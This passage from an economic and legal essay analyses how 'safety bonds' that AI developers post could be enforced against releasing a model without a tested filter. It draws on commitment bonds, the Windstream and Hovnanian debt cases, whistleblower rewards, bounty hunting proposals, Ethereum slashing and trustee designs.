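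Developers can reduce the risk by posting their bonds separately and by not discussing launch dates or prices with each other. A penalty for releasing a model without a specific test would be safer than one for releasing it before an agreed date. Developers can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge their plan.

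Antitrust law is less useful against a truce, because companies that independently decide not to sue each other have usually made no agreement. The law can do more if they negotiate a truce. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million in the diesel case because it had told the Commission about the cartel. A safety bond could give rivals a similar reason to reveal a secret truce by letting the first to do so keep its own bond.

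## Selling the right to the forfeit to investors

Outside investors face no counterclaims, and they might also pay for the right to claim a forfeit. Abramowicz and Ayres propose a "commitment bond", in which whoever makes a promise sells the right to the forfeit. The buyer pays in advance and collects if the promise is broken.

In their example, a dieter wants to lose thirty pounds in a year and has a 10% chance of succeeding with nothing at stake, or a 40% chance with $10,000 at stake. An ordinary commitment contract pays the dieter nothing for risking the money. But a buyer should be willing to pay close to $6,000 for the right to the forfeit, since it carries a 60% chance of collecting $10,000, or somewhat less after allowing for the risk and the cost of collecting. The dieter keeps the payment either way, so failing still costs $10,000.

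In the deposit version, the dieter hands over the $10,000 at the start, receives $6,000 from the buyer, and gets the deposit back if the diet succeeds. The dieter in effect pays $4,000 for a chance at $10,000, much like a bet on oneself. Bookmakers already take such bets. Graham Trow paid the British firm William Hill the equivalent of $68 and received $1,900 when he lost 28 pounds in 56 days.

### What investors would pay for the $500 million

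An investor with no goodwill to lose would, like a rival, value a claim at $290 million after a breach. If the developer has a 2% chance of breaking its promise, the right to claim is worth about $5.8 million at the start. Selling that right would cover nearly all of the developer's own expected loss of $6.2 million, which includes its legal costs.

The sale would not make the bond cheap, though, because keeping $500 million in trust for a year would cost the developer $25 million to $50 million at the rates used earlier. A developer with a 40% chance of breaking its promise could sell the right for $116 million, so the least reliable developers would gain most from selling. Even then, the developer would keep the money from the sale whether or not it waited for the filter, so the price wouldn't affect its decision to release the model.

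Selling the right also solves the legal problem of a promise that nobody has paid for. But the contract looks like a bet, which some American states won't enforce, and regulators might treat it as a security or a derivative.

### Reading the chance of a breach from the price

If investors would pay $29 million for a right that is worth $290 million after a breach, they presumably think a breach is 10% likely. If they could resell the right, a jump in its price shortly before a release might be a sign to the public that the filter was not ready.

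However, the price also depends on how likely investors think they are to collect. A price of $5.8 million could mean that they see a 2% chance of breach and expect to win 60% of the time, or that they see a 5.8% chance and expect to win only 22% of the time. The NZ$300 that someone paid for James Hurman's promise to stop smoking was ambiguous for the same reason.

Vague wording would distort the price even more. Suppose it gave a false claim a 10% chance of success, making the claim worth $40 million to an investor after legal costs. Investors would then expect to file one whenever the developer kept its promise, which would raise the price from $5.8 million to $45 million. Anyone who estimated the chance of a breach from that price and ignored false claims would put it at about 16% when it was really 2%.

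Abramowicz and Ayres also suggest setting the size of the forfeit by auction. A smoker who wants a 75% chance of quitting could promise to forfeit four times the winning bid. If a $1 million forfeit is needed to produce that chance, the winning bid should be about $250,000. Similarly, a regulator that wanted to keep the chance of a breach to 2% or less could make the developer raise its forfeit until investors would pay only about 1.2% of it. That figure is below 2% because a breach doesn't always lead to payment.

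### Investors who want the promise to fail

Investors who profit from a breach might try to cause one. Abramowicz and Ayres raise this concern about governments. If a government promised to spend more on schools, bondholders could give money to politicians who opposed the spending. Investors in a developer's bond could hire away its filter team, as a rival might, or pay the outside testers to work slowly. Someone who owned the whole claim would stand to gain about $23 million by raising the chance of a breach from 2% to 10%, as much as a rival with a full share.

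Their most practical remedy is to spread the claim among many owners. No person or affiliated group could redeem more than 2% of the bonds, so no holder could collect more than $10 million from the developer's bond. Raising the chance of a breach to 10% would then be worth only about $460,000 to each holder. That wouldn't cover the cost of poaching a team of engineers, though it might be enough for a bribe.

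The cap would also discourage claims, just as dividing the forfeit among ten charities would. A 2% holder could collect at most $10 million, and would spend that much on legal costs. Abramowicz and Ayres would therefore let bondholders cooperate to enforce the promise, but not to undermine it. A simpler solution is to have a trustee bring the claim, as with corporate bonds, and take its costs from the forfeit.

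The developer could also have friendly investors buy the whole claim before the release, since at $5.8 million it would cost far less than early release is worth. The cap would let each investor redeem only 2%, but if the unredeemed money went back to the developer, buying the bonds would be a cheap way to waive the forfeit. The terms should send that money to someone whom neither the developer nor the bondholders favour.

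Investors could also get around the cap by making side bets. A holder of 2% could sign a private contract with a bank to receive another $100 million if the developer forfeited its bond. Investors can already profit from a listed developer's troubles by betting against its shares. A $1 billion bet would make $85 million if the shares fell 8.5%, as Anthropic's did on their second day of trading. The bond would add only a little to the temptation that some investors already face.

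Abramowicz and Ayres's second remedy is to limit who may buy. A government could sell only to foreigners, who can't contribute to American campaigns, and refuse to pay if Americans ended up with the bonds. A developer would instead need to exclude rivals, its own staff, the outside testers and any fund they controlled.

The developer should also exclude its own large shareholders from the sale. A fund with $10 billion of the developer's shares would lose $10 million if a claim on the bond lowered their price by 0.1%, which is more than the $6 million it could expect from a 2% stake in the bond. Pension funds and insurers with few shares in AI companies would make better buyers, but big index funds would not.

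A government could also refuse to pay any bondholder that lobbies against the promise. To keep the rule neutral, it might refuse to pay those that lobby for the promise too, while allowing small, uncoordinated political donations. For a developer's bond, the neutral rule would oddly punish a safety group that held 1% of the claim and urged the company to finish its filter.

A better rule would cancel the rights of any bondholder that hired, paid or privately contacted the people who build and test the filter. A judge could check for these acts more easily than for a bondholder's motives. But the rule can't stop a bondholder from investing in a competing model to pressure the developer to move faster.

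Abramowicz and Ayres propose a market test for whether such remedies are enough. Before issuing any bonds, the developer asks investors to bid on issues of different sizes. If investors offered $5.8 million for the right to a $500 million forfeit but $30 million for the right to a $1 billion one, their bids would imply a 2% chance of a breach with the smaller bond and about 5% with the larger. The larger bond would increase the risk of a breach through investor interference by more than it reduced the risk by deterring the developer, so the developer should not issue it.

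### Several promises to the same outsiders

Competing developers could each sell a bond to outside investors on condition that the others did so too. Abramowicz and Ayres call these mutual commitment bonds. They give the example of a trade agreement between the United States and France in which each country would owe bondholders three times the damage from any breach. If the United States imposed tariffs that cost France $100 million, it would owe investors $300 million. The investors would bring the complaint, so France would not have to confront an ally.

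This would also suit AI developers that share cloud suppliers or customers and don't want to sue each other, and it would prevent the silent truce described earlier. The developers would still need antitrust advice, because they would be agreeing on safeguards with their competitors.

Some mutual bonds make everyone pay if anyone fails. Abramowicz and Ayres imagine factories along a river where nobody can tell which one is polluting. Each factory promises to pay a large fine if the total pollution exceeds a limit. The clean factories might propose this themselves, and any factory that refused would look guilty.

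For AI developers, shared liability makes more sense for harms that nobody can trace to a particular model than for a missing filter. If three developers each had a 2% chance of releasing a model without the filter, each would face nearly a 6% chance of a shared forfeit. Once one of them had released such a model, all three would also have a $500 million incentive to help hide it.

Robert Cooter and Ariel Porat described a related idea, anti-insurance, in 2002. It deals with losses that two parties can both help to prevent. Suppose that misuse of a model would cost a hospital $10 million, and that either the developer or the hospital could prevent the misuse. The hospital has less reason to be careful if the developer has to compensate it, and the developer has less reason if it doesn't. Under anti-insurance, the hospital bears its own loss and the developer also pays $10 million to an outsider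 who bought the right to that payment in advance, so the developer and the hospital each stand to lose the full $10 million.

The same reasoning favours selling the right to investors over paying the forfeit to the team that tests the filter. The developer's loss stays the same, but the testers gain nothing from a breach.

### Aurelius and Windstream

The hedge fund Aurelius shows how determined an investor can be once it owns a claim. In 2013 Windstream, an American telecoms company, borrowed $700 million through notes due in 2023. Its contract with the noteholders restricted it from selling its assets and leasing them back. In 2015 it moved much of its cable network into a separate company and had its parent company sign the lease. The subsidiaries that had owned the cables kept using them and supplied the money for the rent. According to the court's opinion in *U.S. Bank National Association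 v. Windstream Services, LLC* (2019), Windstream's former general counsel later admitted that only the parent signed partly to avoid "a clear violation".

The case began two years later. The notes were trading at a discount, and Aurelius bought more than the 25% of them it needed to give formal notice of a breach. It gave notice in September 2017 and then directed the noteholders' trustee to sue.

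Windstream tried to get a waiver by outvoting Aurelius. It swapped some of its other debt for more than $560 million of new notes, whose holders agreed to excuse the breach. Fewer than 30% of the original noteholders voted for the waiver. In February 2019, Judge Jesse Furman ruled that Windstream had broken its promise and that the waiver was invalid. He awarded Aurelius $310.5 million.

Ten days later Windstream filed for bankruptcy. According to Bloomberg, the ruling had allowed other creditors to demand repayment of about $5.8 billion in loans and bonds. Windstream's chief executive, Tony Thomas, accused Aurelius of "predatory market manipulation" through credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a company defaults.

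Schiller and Berro (2019) report in *Court Rejects Windstream's Defenses and Awards Aurelius $310.5 Million* that Aurelius had bought such swaps as well as Windstream's notes before giving notice. If the swaps were large enough, Aurelius would have gained more from Windstream's default than it lost on its notes. In *Hedge Fund Titans Aurelius and Elliott Clash in Distressed Deal*, McNeely and Ronalds-Hannon quote a lawyer who said in court that Aurelius had "scoured the landscape to find a default it could prosecute".

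In *The Myth of Creditor Sabotage*, Buccola, Mah and Zhang doubt that Aurelius wanted to ruin Windstream. They think it bought cheap notes to collect a "breach tax" from the company, and may have used swaps only to protect itself while it waited. They also argue that sabotage rarely pays, because other investors can profit by lending a threatened company the cash it needs. Buccola represented Aurelius until 2012, and none of the three saw its books, so its motives remain uncertain.

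Aurelius said that Windstream could have settled for less than it spent on fighting. In *Aurelius Responds to Windstream's Statement Regarding Court Decision* (2019), the fund welcomed an appeal because Windstream would have had to post security that guaranteed payment of its notes. Windstream went bankrupt six days after that statement. A safety bond held in trust from the start would avoid the risk that a company goes bankrupt before it posts security.

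Windstream had committed the breach two years earlier, so Aurelius did not cause it, whatever its motives. Aurelius found a violation that no other noteholder had acted on, rejected the waiver and pursued the claim for 17 months. This is encouraging evidence that investors would enforce a safety bond. However, Aurelius could do this because it held a large share. With a 2% cap, it would have needed at least 12 other holders to reach the 25% threshold.

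A safety bond should therefore let any holder give notice of a breach, even if it caps how much each can collect. The terms should also stop the developer from issuing more claims to friendly investors who would vote for a waiver. The developer's lenders should agree that a forfeit does not entitle them to demand early repayment, so that a $500 million claim can't bankrupt the company by triggering its other debts.

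### Paying a company to default

Investors more clearly caused the default of the American homebuilder Hovnanian. The company agreed to default on some of its debt in exchange for a low-cost loan from GSO, part of the investment firm Blackstone, according to IFR's *CFTC steps into debate on voluntary defaults*. GSO stood to receive a large payment on its credit default swaps once Hovnanian defaulted. Another fund, Solus, sued, and the parties settled in May 2018 (Bloomberg, 2018).

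In effect, the investors who had sold the swaps would have paid for Hovnanian's cheap loan. A safety bond is different because the developer puts up the money that would be forfeited. If an investor offered the developer $100 million to release the model early, that would be far less than the $500 million the developer could lose. But if traders could bet large sums on whether the developer would keep its promise, one of them might win enough from the others to make a bribe worthwhile. The bond's terms should forbid the developer from accepting anything from people who would profit from a breach.

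American and British regulators warned in June 2019 that such strategies could damage confidence in credit markets. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission had counted 14 opportunistic uses of credit default swaps in two and a half years, according to vLex's *CFTC Scrutiny Of Opportunistic CDS Strategies Extends Beyond Manufactured Credit Events*. Companies also began adding terms to new bonds that limit investors who would gain from the company's failure, as Cahill's *Indenture Restrictions Applicable to "Net Short" Investors and Related Provisions* (2019) describes. Buccola and colleagues warn that some of the proposed legal reforms could make borrowing more expensive.

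### Bonds that cost more when a company misses a target

Companies already use sustainability-linked bonds on a large scale to sell investors the right to a penalty. Such a bond is a loan whose interest rate usually rises if the borrower misses an environmental or social target. The Italian energy company Enel issued the first prominent one in 2019. Investors may accept a lower starting rate in exchange, in effect paying in advance for the possible penalty.

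Borrowers pay more interest when they miss their targets. Greece's Public Power Corporation promised to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 40% between 2019 and 2022 but managed only 36%. Its interest rate rose by half a percentage point on €775 million of bonds, which added almost €4 million a year to its interest payments. Enel missed its 2023 target for emissions per unit of electricity, partly because the Italian government had asked power companies to burn more coal during the gas crisis. It still had to pay an extra quarter of a percentage point on more than €10 billion of bonds.

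The companies reported figures that outside auditors checked, and the contracts set the new interest rate, so no investor had to look for these breaches or sue. A safety bond could work in the same way if compliance were as easy to measure as a power company's emissions, but a judge may have to decide whether testers really tried to bypass a filter.

The penalties are also very small. Enel's extra interest came to roughly €25 million a year, about 0.4% of its ordinary profit for 2023. Julian Kölbel and Adrien-Paul Lambillon found in *Who Pays for Sustainability?* (2022) that the average issuer saved more in interest than it could lose by missing its target. Investors seem to have paid extra for the green label, so the bonds' prices would be a poor guide to the chance of a missed target. Buyers who wanted to support AI safety might distort a safety bond's price in the same way.

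Issuers have also found ways to shrink the penalty. Imtiaz Ul Haq and Djeneba Doumbia showed in *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (2022) that a borrower can set the target date close to the end of the loan, so that the higher rate applies only briefly, or keep the right to repay early. A developer could similarly choose a deadline that falls after its bond expires.

Some borrowers pay a charity instead, so that investors don't profit from an environmental failure. In 2020, Great Portland Estates, a London property company, arranged a £450 million credit line with an interest rate that could move by up to 0.025 percentage points depending on the company's environmental performance, with the adjustment going to charity. Even if the company borrowed the full amount, this would be only about £110,000 a year. Some Japanese companies have also promised to donate if they miss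 a bond's target.

No study appears to have shown whether companies try harder when the penalty goes to investors or to a charity, and penalties this small could hardly settle the question. Paying the penalty to a charity removes investors' reason to hope for failure, but it also removes their financial reason to question the company's figures, so the auditor matters more.

### Investors who lose money when AI causes harm

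Some writers have proposed catastrophe bonds for AI, which would give investors nearly the opposite interest, because investors would lose their money if a defined disaster occurred. With $500 million at stake and a 2% chance of disaster each year, investors would want at least $10 million a year on top of what they could earn safely elsewhere.

| What happens | Investors with the right to a safety bond | Investors in a catastrophe bond |
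|---|---|---|
| At the start | Pay the developer about $5.8 million | Put up $500 million |
| The developer keeps its promise and no disaster occurs | Lose what they paid | Get their money back with interest |
| The developer breaks its promise but no disaster occurs | Can claim $500 million | Get their money back with interest |
| A disaster occurs although the developer kept its promise | Lose what they paid | Lose up to $500 million |

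Catastrophe bond investors would want the developer to be careful, but they would have no claim against a developer that broke its promise and happened to avoid a disaster. After a disaster, they would also have a reason to argue that it didn't meet the contract's definition.

A developer could try to combine the two by selling the right to its forfeit only to investors who also held its catastrophe bonds, and who would therefore lose money if an unfiltered model caused a disaster. But if releasing the model without a filter raised the chance of disaster by one percentage point, an investor with $500 million of catastrophe bonds would expect to lose only $5 million more on them. The same investor would gain $290 million from the breach, and would need $29 billion of catastrophe bonds to cancel that gain.

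## Separating who claims from who is paid

Self-collection occurs when a developer controls the recipient of its own bond, so it can forfeit $500 million and still have the money. A rule against paying affiliates only partly prevents this, because the developer may find a supplier or friend willing to take the money and secretly return it.

A bond can limit the damage by burning part of the forfeit, which means destroying the money or sending it where neither the developer nor the claimant benefits. The developer's loss is still *F*(1 − *as*). If an affiliate (*a* = 1) gets half of a $500 million forfeit (*s* = 0.5) and the trustee burns the rest, the developer loses $250 million.

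Burning part of a forfeited bond helps when anyone can file a claim and the first to file collects a share. A developer that expects a stranger to file could then have an affiliate file first, concede the case and recover part of its money. Burning more of the bond shrinks the share the developer can recover this way. Burning doesn't help if the affiliate is the only party that can claim, because it would never file.

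But a smaller share also makes it cheaper for the developer to buy a waiver from a stranger. The table uses the running example, with one stranger who knows about the breach and agrees to a price halfway between the least the stranger would accept and the most the developer would pay.

| Claimant's share | Cost of self-collection | Price of a waiver | Cheapest way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $450 million | No reason to claim | Nothing |
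| 20% | $400 million | $170 million | $170 million |
| 40% | $300 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| 50% | $250 million | $215 million | $215 million |
| 60% | $200 million | $230 million | $200 million |
| 80% | $100 million | $260 million | $100 million |
| 100% | Nothing | $290 million | Nothing |

Early release is worth $200 million to the developer, so a $500 million bond works only if the claimant's share of the forfeit is between 40% and 60%. The best share is about 55%, where either way of avoiding the full forfeit costs the developer $223 million. If the developer can make the claimant a take-it-or-leave-it offer for the waiver, no share makes a $500 million bond work. The bond would have to exceed $583 million, with about two thirds going to the claimant.

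This trade-off is much less severe when several people know about the breach, because the developer then has to silence all of them.

### Rewards for informants

The US False Claims Act lets a private informant sue a company that defrauds the federal government. The government can take over the case, and a company that loses pays up to three times the government's loss plus penalties. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* puts the informant's usual share of the recovery at 15% to 30%, and the government keeps the rest.

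Informants filed 1,297 of these suits in the year to September 2025, up from 980 the year before. Their suits accounted for more than $5.3 billion of the $6.8 billion total. The government has not collected the full total. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that it includes a $1.6 billion judgment against a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that is still on appeal.

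Informants' lawyers usually work for a share of the reward, and a company that loses also pays the informant's reasonable legal fees. An employee with good evidence therefore doesn't need much money to bring a case. Once the case is filed, the informant can drop it only if the court and the Attorney General consent.

A company can still try to buy an informant's silence before anyone files. In 1995 a federal appeals court let a former Northrop employee sue even though he had taken the company's money and signed a release in an earlier settlement, because the government had not known about his allegations when he signed. The earlier suggestion that a bond should void every waiver is similar to this ruling but broader, since courts have been more willing to enforce a release when the government already knew of the fraud.

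Defendants have also challenged the Act itself. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that its informant provisions were unconstitutional because informants exercise government power without a proper appointment. The Eleventh Circuit threw out that ruling on 1 September 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026). The court held that informants are not government officers, but sent the case back for the judge to consider two other arguments about presidential power. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* reports that similar challenges are pending in two other appeals courts.

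A safety bond should avoid this problem if it is a private contract, because its informants would be enforcing a promise the developer had made to them, without using any government power. A state law that let informants collect penalties from AI developers would also avoid these federal objections, but a federal law might face them.

### Bounty hunters and insured fines

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, makes a more radical proposal in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, published on Overcoming Bias. Bounty hunters would replace police and prosecutors, gathering evidence at their own expense and collecting a bounty for each conviction. Offenders would pay fines, and everyone would have to carry enough insurance to cover any fines they incurred.

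The bounty need not equal the fine, but Hanson's *Privatizing Crime Detecting & Enforcing* lists problems with a gap in either direction. If the bounty is larger, an offender and a hunter can stage a crime and share the profit. For example, if a donor raised the claimant's reward for a forfeited $500 million safety bond to $600 million, a fake breach would yield a $100 million profit. If the fine is larger, the offender and hunter can both gain by keeping the crime out of court.

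Hanson expects the fine to be much larger than the bounty. Competition should push the hunters' costs up to about the size of the bounty, and the fine has to cover those costs as well as the harm from the crime. Overcoming Bias' *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* discusses the private deals that would follow between hunters and offenders. An offender has to worry that the hunter is bluffing, secretly recording the conversation or planning to come back for more, and that another hunter has the same evidence.

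Hanson doesn't think these obstacles are enough when the fine is more than about three times the bounty. In that case, he would ban private deals and most contact between hunters and insurers. In the running example, the ban would apply to any reward below about $167 million. Hunters could then no longer help prevent crimes, a drawback Hanson reluctantly accepts.

That seems a bad trade-off for a safety bond, because a warning before the release could keep the unfiltered model off the market. Outsiders could instead send warnings to the trustee, who would pay a modest fee for each one that proved correct. An informant who waited for the full reward would risk someone else warning the trustee first.

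The website Extinction Bounties proposes using Hanson's system against dangerous AI development. On the site, *The Catches* describes a hypothetical lab that faces a $50 million fine for secretly training a dangerous model. The bounty hunter who caught it would earn $10 million for reporting it, so the lab offers $15 million for silence. If the hunter accepts, the lab saves $35 million and the hunter makes $5 million more than by reporting.

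Offenders might also report themselves. Extinction Bounties' *What About Turning Yourself In?* considers someone who has been running banned AI experiments, expects to be caught, and could collect the bounty by reporting the offence first. One reason it gives for allowing this is that society benefits when offenders confess quickly. Hanson would pay self-reporters no bounty but would lower their fine, since a confession saves everyone the cost of an investigation.

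A safety bond could similarly reduce the forfeit to $300 million if the developer confessed within a week. A developer sure that someone would file a claim would expect to lose $310 million, including its legal costs, if it stayed quiet, so it would have a small reason to confess. Even after confessing, it would lose more than the $200 million it gained from early release. But if it saw only a 50% chance that anyone would file, it would expect to lose $155 million by staying quiet, so it would release the model early and say nothing.

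The website also describes moles, who join a dangerous project to report it later. They would be useful if they only watched, but a filter engineer who could earn $100 million from a breach might be tempted to sabotage the filter test and hide the result. Excluding everyone involved from the reward would prevent this, but it would also silence engineers who had released the model under orders. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Continues Its Trend of Strengthening Incentives to Report Corporate Misconduct*, the Justice Department bars participants from one of its reward programmes but lets them seek protection from prosecution through another. The False Claims Act is more flexible, letting a court cut the reward of an informant who planned and started the fraud.

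Insurance is the hardest part of Hanson's system to combine with a safety bond. If an insurer covers the $500 million, a developer that breaks its promise loses little beyond a higher premium next time. The insurer would want to inspect the filter before the release, so it could be a useful extra check if it could stop the release. But it might also misuse what it learned. A short story in Extinction Bounties' *The Forward* ends with rumours that an insurer's staff sold their evidence back to the founder of the company they investigated. A bond should forbid insurance unless the insurer can block the release.

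### Burning a cheater's deposit

The most extensive experience with burning forfeits comes from blockchains. Ethereum is a shared financial ledger maintained by computers called validators. Each validator's owner deposits at least 32 ETH, the ledger's currency, and can lose some or all of it if the validator signs two contradictory versions of the ledger.

*Slasher* (Buterin, 2014) described an early form of this penalty. Anyone who caught a cheater could publish the two conflicting signatures. The system would then cancel the cheater's signing reward and give 33% of it to the informant. A cheater who reported itself from a second account would still lose two thirds of the reward.

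Ethereum's present rules are different. eth2book.info's *Slashing* explains that Ethereum introduced an initial penalty to make it costly for validators to report themselves. The penalty used to be 1/32 of the validator's stake, while the reward for reporting was 1/512. Ethereum's *Electra*, the specification for an upgrade that took effect in 2025, sets both at 1/4096. For a validator with 32 ETH, the penalty therefore fell from 1 ETH to about 0.0078 ETH, and the reward fell from 0.0625 ETH to the same amount.

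| | Before Electra | Since Electra |
|---|---|---|
| Initial penalty | 1 ETH | 0.0078 ETH |
| Reward for reporting | 0.0625 ETH | 0.0078 ETH |
| Part of the initial penalty burned | 94% | None |

A validator that reports itself would now get this penalty back. It would still lose about 0.05 ETH for missing its duties during the 36 days it must wait before leaving, according to Figment's *Beyond the Basics*. The reporter therefore gets about 14% of what an isolated offender loses, and the system burns the rest.

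A further penalty rises with the amount that other validators forfeit at around the same time. If a third of all deposited ETH is involved, which would suggest a coordinated attack, each offender loses its whole deposit. The reward doesn't rise with this penalty, so nearly all of the deposit is burned. In *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251*, mike and barnabé (2023) called this further penalty the system's main economic protection and thought the initial penalty could be much smaller for large validators.

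Ethereum's *EIP-7251* raised the maximum stake per validator from 32 to 2,048 ETH. At the old penalty rate, one mistake would have immediately cost the largest validators 64 ETH, so developers cut the initial penalty to encourage large operators to merge their validators. They also had to cut the reward, which would otherwise have been eight times the initial penalty. Notes from a developers' call, *EIP-7251 MaxEB Breakout Call #6* (2024), say the reward was cut to avoid creating extra ETH.

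The reward can be this small because two contradictory signatures prove the offence with almost no work or expense. It goes to the validator that adds the evidence to the ledger, not to whoever finds it, because that validator could copy the finder's report and claim it as its own. According to eth2book.info, enough volunteers search for offences anyway. Bribing one of them would achieve little, because anyone else can find the same signatures. A safety bond can't rely on such a small reward, because proving that testers never really tried to bypass a filter might take months and cost millions.

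Disputes on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, are slightly more like a lawsuit. Someone posts a claim about the result of the network's computations and backs it with 3,600 ETH. Others have about a week to dispute it, and must put up money too. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* says the honest side gets its money back and the dishonest side loses everything it put up. The defenders receive 1% of the confiscated money, and the rest goes to a treasury controlled by holders of the network's tokens. *AIP*, the proposal for the system, notes that those holders would have to vote to pay even the 1%.

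The honest side gets so little because an attacker could control both sides of a dispute. A dispute can delay withdrawals from the network by another week. If the winner took the whole deposit, an attacker could post a false claim, dispute it from a second account and cause the delay almost for free. With a 1% reward, the attacker would lose about 3,564 of the 3,600 ETH deposit.

Small rewards may also lead people to stop checking if they expect to find nothing wrong. Arbitrum is considering "attention challenges" that would pay checkers for doing their job. A safety bond's trustee could similarly plant a flaw in a set of test records occasionally and pay whoever found it.

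*AIP BOLD Security Analysis* discusses holding back the honest side's reward for six months as another protection against attackers who dispute their own claims. The delay would give the network's members time to notice the scheme and cancel the payment. Delaying an informant's reward would likewise give a judge time to discover that the informant was working for the developer.

A trustee can't burn dollars as easily as a blockchain burns its own currency. The closest equivalent may be paying them into the US Treasury's account for gifts that reduce the public debt. But the money doesn't have to be destroyed, because a charity or a government can receive it without creating a waiver problem, as long as it has no say in whether anyone files a claim.

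### Different sums for the two sides

Polinsky and Yeon-Koo Che gave the general argument for separating what the company pays from what the victim receives in *Decoupling Liability* (1991). In their model, victims sue if the award would cover their costs, and companies take more care if they expect to pay more. A court can raise the company's payment and lower the victim's award so that fewer victims sue but companies take as much care as before. The best policy makes the company pay as much as it can, while the victim's award may be smaller or larger than the company's payment.

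Suppose the forfeit is $500 million, claimants file after 80% of breaches, and each claim has a 60% chance of success. The developer would then expect to forfeit $240 million per breach. If claimants were offered a smaller award and filed after only 60% of breaches, a $667 million bond would produce the same expected forfeit.

The savings would be tiny, though. A case costs the two sides $20 million in total. If the developer has a 2% chance of breaking its promise, avoiding one case in every five breaches saves only $80,000 on average. Keeping another $167 million in trust for a year would cost roughly $8 million to $17 million. The better reasons to pay the claimant less are to discourage false claims and induced breaches.

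Some American states take a share of punitive damages in private lawsuits, as Oregon did in the Altria case. The person who sued pays for the case and usually decides whether to settle it. In 2010 Oregon's highest court held that the plaintiff and defendant could settle without the state's consent after a jury's verdict but before the judgment, which let them divide the state's share between themselves. A bond should prevent this by requiring the trustee to pay every recipient once the judge finds a breach, regardless of any agreement between the developer and the claimant.

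### Money that can only pay for punishment

A claim still needs funding, and a small watchdog may not have $10 million. *Reversible Rewards*, by Ben-Shahar and Bradford, shows how an enforcer can double the effect of a limited budget. The enforcer sets money aside and offers it to a company as a reward for obeying a rule. If the company refuses, the enforcer can spend the money only on punishing it.

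For example, a government could offer a developer $10 million to wait for the filter before releasing its model. A developer that released the model early would give up the $10 million and face a lawsuit funded with it. Restricting the money to that use makes the threat of a lawsuit believable, because an enforcer that could keep the money might prefer to avoid a difficult case.

A $20 million difference wouldn't deter a developer that gains $200 million from early release. The money has a much larger effect alongside a bond. If nobody else could afford to file a claim, a $10 million legal fund would raise the developer's expected loss from zero to $310 million.

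The reward is expensive because the government would usually be paying a developer that meant to keep its promise anyway. It might also encourage other developers to threaten a breach to get an offer too. A bond can avoid both problems because the developer supplies the $10 million and gets it back if nobody brings a valid claim. The developer could still make a deal with whoever controlled the fund, who might spend the money on a deliberately weak case. Part of the lawyers' pay should therefore depend on winning.

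### Trustees and automatic payment

A professional trustee, rather than an informant, could file the claim. It would receive a fixed fee and no part of the forfeit, so it would have no reason to cause a breach. Unlike a research fund's own trustees, it would not be hoping for gifts from the developer. But it would also gain nothing from a successful claim, so it might do as little as possible.

After the 2008 financial crisis, investors sued several large banks that served as trustees for American mortgage securities, for failing to act on bad loans. The banks argued that their contracts did not require them to look for problems. A safety bond's trustee therefore needs a duty to investigate as well as a duty to claim, and a budget for investigations. An outsider should be able to have the trustee replaced, as with a research fund's trustees, because the developer could promise it other profitable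 business.

The bond could pay out automatically unless the developer shows that it kept its promise, so nobody would have to file a claim in obvious cases. stickK does this by charging users who fail to report. Similarly, American coal companies post bonds before they start mining, and to get the money back they have to apply for it and show inspectors that they have restored the land.

The AI developer's proof could be a certificate from the outside team. If the developer released the model without one, the trustee would pay out the $500 million. The developer would bear the cost of getting the certificate, and no claimant could sell it a waiver.

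The developer would have to corrupt the testers instead, and a false certificate would be worth up to $200 million to it. Honest testers might refuse to sign by mistake, and greedy ones might demand a large payment for signing. Requiring two certificates would make corruption harder but mistaken refusals more common. Suppose each team has a 5% chance of being corruptible and a 2% chance of wrongly refusing to sign.

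| Rule | Chance of a corrupt certificate | Chance of a wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| One team | 5% | 2% |
| Two teams, both must sign | 0.25% | About 4% |
| Two teams, either can sign | Almost 10% | 0.04% |

A 4% chance of wrongly losing $500 million would cost an honest developer $20 million on average. Most of that cost would disappear if the developer could prove its case to the judge when a team refuses to sign.

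### A combined design for the $500 million

Combining these methods can offset their individual weaknesses. Suppose the developer puts $500 million in trust for a year, along with $2 million for monitoring and a $10 million legal fund. The bond divides the roles as follows.

| Role | Who fills it | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | An outside team that certifies the filter | A fixed fee |
| Claimant if there is no certificate | The trustee, who must act | A fixed fee |
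| Claimant if the certificate is false | Anyone, including current and former staff | 20% of the forfeit |
| Recipient | A charity drawn by lot after the judge finds a breach | The rest of the forfeit |

The lottery includes only charities that have never taken money from the developer or its founders. With 50 charities on the list, each would have a 2% chance of being chosen. None could file a claim or stop one, so none could offer to drop a claim in return for money. For simplicity, we assume that the developer doesn't care which charity wins.

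If the developer releases the model without a certificate, everyone can see the breach. The trustee notifies the judge, and the developer has a month to prove that the filter passed its test. If the developer forfeits the bond in 95% of such cases, it expects to lose $475 million by releasing early, so it waits for the certificate.

A false certificate is harder to deal with. An employee who knows the certificate is false can take the evidence to the trustee's technical adviser. If the adviser thinks a breach probably occurred, the legal fund pays for the case. The employee can bring the case without the adviser's support, but would then have to find the $10 million elsewhere. As before, a 20% share is too small to make a false claim worth filing.

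If someone files a genuine claim, the developer expects to lose $310 million, as before. It will therefore wait for the filter only if it thinks there is at least a 65% chance that someone will file. Five people who know the truth, each with a 20% chance of coming forward, would be just enough, since the chance that at least one of them files is 67%. This assumes they decide independently. If they are close colleagues who all trust the same manager, the real chance could be much lower.

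The developer could try to buy their silence. If filing would cost each of them $5 million in lost earnings, each would expect to gain $55 million from a claim. Buying all five waivers one at a time would cost at least $275 million, more than early release is worth, but an all-or-nothing offer might cost only about $55 million in total, because each person has a one-in-five chance of filing first. The bond therefore needs the rules described earlier that make waivers unenforceable and keep an inquiry going if the informant withdraws.

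A developer that expected one of the five to file could have a friend claim the reward first. The developer would recover $100 million but still lose $400 million, twice its gain. The trustee would hold the reward for six months, and the friend would lose it if the connection was discovered.

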